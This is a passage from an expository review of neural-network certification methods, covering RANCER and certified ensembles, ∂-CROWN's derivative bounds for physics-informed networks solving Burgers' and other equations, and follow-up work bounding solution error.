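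The certificate has the same form as ANCER's but uses a general covariance matrix Σ, so a change δ is safe if √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) is less than r. Choosing Σ is difficult because an unrestricted matrix for a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million separate entries, compared with ANCER's 3,072.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* quotes CIFAR-10 results for RANCER of 81% at radius 0.25, 48% at 0.5 and 11% at 1.0. ANCER's best figures at those radii are 85%, 77% and 53%. RANCER's rotated ellipsoids include all of ANCER's as special cases, so its lower numbers must come from the search or the underlying networks rather than the theory. RANCER also needs a memory when it adapts the noise to each input, so it doesn't solve the problem of input order.

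### Certified ensembles

Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, extend the Lipschitz argument behind ANCER. An ordinary Lipschitz constant limits the length of a score's gradient, the vector that shows how fast the score changes in each direction. A score is S-Lipschitz if its gradient always stays within a chosen set S, which can have any shape. A ball gives the ordinary condition, and an ellipsoid gives certificates like ANCER's. When the input moves by δ, the score can rise by at most the largest value of s·δ over all s in S.

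The team used this to study ensembles, which average the scores of several classifiers. Their main result gives precise conditions under which an ensemble of robust classifiers is more robust than each of its members, and others under which it is less robust.

For example, suppose two classifiers with the same Lipschitz constant each give "cat" a score of 0.6. The first gives "dog" 0.4 and "fox" 0, and the second swaps those two scores, so "cat" leads by 0.2 in each. Their average gives "cat" 0.6 and both rivals 0.2, which doubles both the lead and the certified radius. If both classifiers had "dog" in second place, the ensemble's lead would only be the average of theirs. If one strongly favoured "cat" and the other "dog", the averaged scores could tie, and there would be no certificate.

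## ∂-CROWN: bounding the errors of networks that solve physics equations

∂-CROWN, named after the symbol for a partial derivative, produces deterministic certificates that cover a network's whole working range, whereas each ANCER certificate covers only the region around a single image. Covering the whole range is feasible because the networks it certifies take only a time and a position as input, and because the physics equation serves as the specification. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024), by Eiras, Bibi, Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Philip Torr and M. Pawan Kumar, presents the method. An earlier version won an award at a 2023 workshop.

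### Networks trained on an equation

Burgers' equation is a simplified model of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x² = 0.

Here u(t, x) is the velocity at time t and position x. The first term is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The second comes from the fluid carrying its own velocity along, and the third comes from viscosity, which smooths out differences in velocity. In the standard test problem, t runs from 0 to 1 and x from −1 to 1. The velocity starts as −sin(πx) and stays at zero at both ends.

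A classical solver computes u step by step on a grid. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) instead takes t and x as inputs and returns an estimate of u. It can be trained without a known solution. Software differentiates the network and puts the results into the left-hand side of the equation, which should equal zero. The residual is the amount by which it differs from zero. Training reduces the residual at a set of sample points, along with any mismatch with the conditions set at the start time and at the edges.

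The finished network can be very fast. For the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread through groundwater, Eiras and colleagues quote 59.83 seconds per point for a classical solver and 0.0027 seconds for a published PINN. But the largest squared residual they found for that PINN rose from 0.0011 when they checked 10⁴ random points to 21.09 when they checked 10⁶, because the smaller sample missed a tiny region where the network fails badly.

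Taking more samples lowers this risk without removing it. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite set of samples, one can change a candidate solution by any amount at some other point and leave every sampled residual the same, by adding a smooth bump that vanishes at all the sample points. A particular network may be unable to form such a bump, but one can't tell that from the samples alone. ∂-CROWN gets the missing information from the network's weights.

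### The three conditions

Eiras and colleagues call a PINN globally correct if it meets three conditions, each with its own tolerance:

- **Initial:** |u_θ(0, x) − u₀(x)|² ≤ δ₀ at every position x, where u_θ is the network's output and u₀ the required starting state.
- **Boundary:** the squared mismatch with the boundary condition is at most δ_b at every time. For Burgers' equation this mismatch is just |u_θ(t, ±1)|².
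- **Residual:** |f_θ(t, x)|² ≤ ε at every time and position, where f_θ is the residual.

Existing verifiers could check the initial condition, which involves only the network's output. The residual and some boundary conditions also contain derivatives, and the new method is mainly a way to bound these.

### Bounding the network and its derivatives

∂-CROWN builds on CROWN, a 2018 method for bounding a network's output. The PINNs alternate weighted sums with an S-shaped function, tanh. The sums are easy to bound, and CROWN encloses each tanh between two straight lines over the range of inputs it can receive. If that range is 0 to 1, for example, tanh(y) lies above 0.76y and below 0.79y + 0.07, which are at most 0.1 apart. CROWN substitutes such lines backwards from the output, layer by layer, until the network's output lies between two linear functions of t and x. A linear function on a rectangle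 is largest at a corner, so the last step is simple arithmetic.

The derivatives follow from the chain rule:

∂z⁽ᵏ⁾/∂x = σ′(y⁽ᵏ⁾) · W⁽ᵏ⁾ · ∂z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾/∂x.

Here y⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input to the tanh functions of layer k, z⁽ᵏ⁾ is their output, W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the layer's weights, and σ′ is the derivative of tanh, taken separately for each neuron. Bounding this expression requires lines above and below σ′, which is a bell-shaped curve. Eiras and colleagues derive these lines for six cases, depending on which parts of the curve the range of inputs covers. The second derivative of tanh, which they need for ∂²u/∂x², requires ten cases. With cruder lines and the same running time, the bound on the Burgers' residual is 33 times larger.

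The method also saves time by reusing earlier results. When the backward pass for a derivative reaches σ′(y⁽ᵏ⁾), ∂-CROWN inserts the linear bounds on y⁽ᵏ⁾ that CROWN has already found, rather than continuing through all the earlier layers to express y⁽ᵏ⁾ in terms of t and x. For a network with L layers, this hybrid pass takes time proportional to L, while full substitution would take time proportional to L². The total time is still quadratic in depth, according to the paper's appendix, because every layer needs its own bounds.

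### Products and splitting

Some terms multiply two varying quantities, such as u · ∂u/∂x in Burgers' equation. A product isn't linear, so ∂-CROWN encloses it between flat planes known as McCormick envelopes. Suppose u lies between −1 and 1, and v between −2 and 3. Then u + 1 and v + 2 can't be negative, and neither can their product. Multiplying out gives a lower plane:

uv ≥ −2u − v − 2.

The same argument with the upper limits, 1 − u and 3 − v, gives another:

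uv ≥ 3u + v − 3.

The mixed pairs give two upper planes. The gap between the product and the envelope is largest at the centre, where u = 0 and v = 0.5. The product there is 0 and both lower planes are at −2.5, so the gap is 2.5. If u ranges only from 0 to 1, the largest gap halves to 1.25.

∂-CROWN blends each pair of planes into one, which keeps the calculation simple but loosens the bound. With an equal blend, the largest gap in the example is 5, and that gap also halves when the range of u halves.

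Smaller regions therefore give tighter bounds, so the last step is to split the domain. ∂-CROWN starts with the full rectangle of times and positions, where the bound is usually too loose to be useful. It then repeatedly takes the region whose bound is furthest from the extremes found by random sampling, cuts it into four, and bounds each piece. The certificate is the worst bound among the remaining pieces. Samples only affect where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample can't make the certificate false. After about 10⁴ seconds on Burgers' equation, this gave a bound of 13 on the squared residual, compared with 151 for a uniform grid.

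### Results for four equations

Eiras and colleagues tested PINNs from earlier research, some of which they retrained with the published code. They ran ∂-CROWN on a laptop with up to two million splits per residual. These are the largest squared residuals they found and the bounds they certified:

| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | 10⁴ samples | 10⁶ samples | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
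| Burgers' | 8 × 20 | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 7 × 40 | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The initial and boundary conditions were much easier to bound. Most took a few minutes, and the slowest took 40. The bounds were often close to the sampled values.

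For Burgers' equation, the true maximum squared residual lies between 0.018, the largest value found in 10⁶ samples, and the certified bound of 0.103. Because ∂-CROWN is incomplete, an engineer who needs a squared residual below 0.05 couldn't tell whether the network meets that limit without more splitting or tighter relaxations.

The two worst networks have the tightest bounds in relative terms, mostly because their residuals are so large. The sampled and certified values differ by about 0.08 for both Burgers' and Allen–Cahn, but that is most of the certified value for Burgers' (0.103) and a small fraction of the one for Allen–Cahn (10.84).

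A tight bound can thus certify that a network satisfies its equation poorly. The diffusion-sorption residual reaches at least 21.09 in the samples and is certified never to exceed 21.34, so the bound is high because the residual is large, not because the calculation is loose. With only 10⁴ samples, the largest residual found would have been 0.0011, and the gap between that and the bound of 21.34 is a good reason to look more closely at the regions with the highest bounds.

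Residuals depend on the scale of the equation, so one can't rank networks for different equations by residual alone. Here, though, comparisons with numerical solvers agree with the bounds. The largest difference between the network's output and the true solution was about 0.004 for Burgers' equation, where the solution runs from −1 to 1. For Allen–Cahn it was 0.86 on the same range, although the average error was only 0.008. For diffusion-sorption it was 0.99, nearly the full range of 0 to 1. The appendix table with these figures mistakenly repeats the sampled maxima in its column of "certified" residuals, but the correct values would lead to the same conclusion.

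Training can also make a network easier to certify. The team retrained the Burgers' PINN on points chosen to have large residuals, similar to adversarial training for image classifiers. The certified bound fell from 0.103 to 0.024, with a sampled maximum of 0.0036. They couldn't get the same training to work stably for Schrödinger's equation.

### How the running time compares

Eiras and colleagues compared ∂-CROWN with two older techniques on the Burgers' residual, giving each 10⁴ seconds. Interval bound propagation passes a range of values from neuron to neuron. It is fast but ignores how the neurons depend on shared inputs. If x is between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1, though the answer is always 0. LiRPA extends CROWN to general calculations and is slower because it substitutes all the way back to the input.

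| Method | Splits in 10⁴ seconds | Bound on the squared residual |
|---|---|---|
| ∂-CROWN | 130,000 | 13 |
| LiRPA | 19,000 | 178 |
| Interval propagation | 5 million | 2,780 |

∂-CROWN performs clearly better, but after nearly three hours its bound was still about 700 times the largest sampled value. Reaching a bound of 0.103 took 28 times as long.

Interval methods can be good enough for easier problems. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) applies interval arithmetic to a PINN with a single input, dividing its domain into 10⁴ pieces, and certifies that the residual never exceeds 0.077. The root-mean-square residual at the 50 training points was 0.019, so even here the average was a poor guide to the worst case.

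Slow certification is a serious obstacle to practical use. Certifying the Burgers' network's residual took three days, compared with 13 minutes to train the network. In the 28 days it took to certify the diffusion-sorption network, the classical solver could have run about 40,000 times at the quoted speed. A standard PINN also solves the equation for only one set of initial and boundary conditions, so changing them usually means training and certifying a new network.

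∂-CROWN could probably run much faster now on better hardware. Its timings come from a laptop's ten-core CPU, while Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a GPU.

Errors would be harder to bound for networks with more inputs. Splitting each region into pieces a tenth as wide in every dimension produces 100 pieces for two inputs, but 10,000 for four inputs (time and three dimensions of space). All four test networks have two inputs, and the largest has about 41,000 parameters, far fewer than the biggest image classifiers that verifiers now handle. The published derivations cover only fully connected networks and derivatives up to second order. Eiras and colleagues see no theoretical barrier to higher orders, but they expect looser bounds because the calculation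 gets deeper. They considered testing PINNs for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow but left them out because neither the training code nor the trained models were public.

### From the residual to the solution

∂-CROWN's main gap is that it bounds the residual, which can be small even when the solution error, which users mostly care about, is large. For example, the equation u′ = 10u with u(0) = 0 has the solution u = 0. If a network starts at the right value but has a constant residual of 0.001, its error grows to about 2.2 by t = 1. With u′ = −10u, the same residual produces an error of at most 0.0001.

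Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no formal guarantee about the solution error. They instead report a correlation, measured only on Burgers' equation. They saved the network at different stages of training and compared its largest sampled residual with its largest difference from a numerical solution. The two tended to fall together. This is useful evidence for that equation, but the example shows that the relation can be completely different for another.

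A proof needs to account for how strongly the equation amplifies errors. Hillebrecht and Unger have worked on bounds of this kind since 2022, using semigroup theory, which describes how a system's state evolves over time. Krasowski, Klausen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in PINNs*, give the formula for one semigroup bound:

error at time t ≤ ∫₀ᵗ M · e^(ω(t−s)) · ‖R(s)‖ ds.

‖R(s)‖ is the overall size of a smoothed version of the residual at time s, and M and ω are constants that depend on the equation. Old errors fade if ω is negative and can grow if it is positive. In their test on the heat equation, ω is about −0.49, and the bound holds but overestimates the error.

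Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, note that Hillebrecht and Unger's guarantees depend on assumptions about the numerical integration. Their method for the heat and wave equations needs no such assumptions. It divides the domain into cells and bounds how much the network's derivatives can vary within each, which gives a rigorous upper bound on the integral of the squared residual. An inequality with a known constant then converts this into a bound on the solution error. Both equations are linear, and the experiments use networks built so that their output is zero at the boundary.

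Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) state in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* that if an equation has a unique solution and a known stability constant C₀, the solution error is at most C₀ times the certified residual, which includes any initial and boundary errors. For Poisson's equation on a unit square, C₀ is 1/8, so a certified residual of 0.032 gave a solution-error bound of 0.0040, compared with a measured error of 0.0018.

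Across five partial differential equations, their bounds were less than three times the measured errors, and certifying each residual took 3 to 45 minutes. They used LiRPA's software, which had done poorly on the Burgers' residual. But their problems were easier. Their Allen–Cahn equation, for example, has 100 times as much diffusion as the version Eiras and colleagues tested, and diffusion smooths the solution. On the Van der Pol oscillator, an ordinary differential equation, their bounds were 34 to 363 times the measured error.

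Two other approaches guarantee ranges for the solution itself. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) uses interval arithmetic to enclose the true solutions of nonlinear ordinary differential equations, including some that blow up in finite time. Anwer and colleagues give guaranteed intervals at chosen points, but only for PINNs that output a set of values on a mesh. They concede that their method has no advantage over classical solvers for a single linear problem, but consider it useful when one network solves many related problems.

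For linear equations, Krasowski and colleagues offer an alternative that takes little computation but gives no guarantee. The error satisfies the original equation with the negative of the residual as a source term, so they solve that equation on a grid. For well-trained PINNs, the resulting error maps were far more accurate than those from a classical solution on the same grid. This seems a sensible first check because it shows where a network is wrong and by how much, whereas ∂-CROWN takes much more computation and gives a guarantee about a less direct quantity.

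### Derivative bounds in other fields

Eiras's thesis presents ∂-CROWN as a general framework for verifying partial derivatives, with PINNs as one application. Another application is the control of robots and vehicles. Engineers often prove that a controlled system is safe with a barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe. If some control action can always keep the number from falling below zero, a system that starts at zero or above can stay safe indefinitely. To check this, engineers multiply the function's gradient by the system's velocity, so if the function is a neural network, they need bounds on its derivatives.

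Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use McCormick envelopes in the same way as Eiras and colleagues, whom they cite. They rearrange the calculation to avoid an extra forward pass that ∂-CROWN needs, and they verify larger networks than earlier methods based on logical solvers could. Their certificate is also more useful than a PINN's residual bound because it proves safety itself, provided that the model of the system is accurate.
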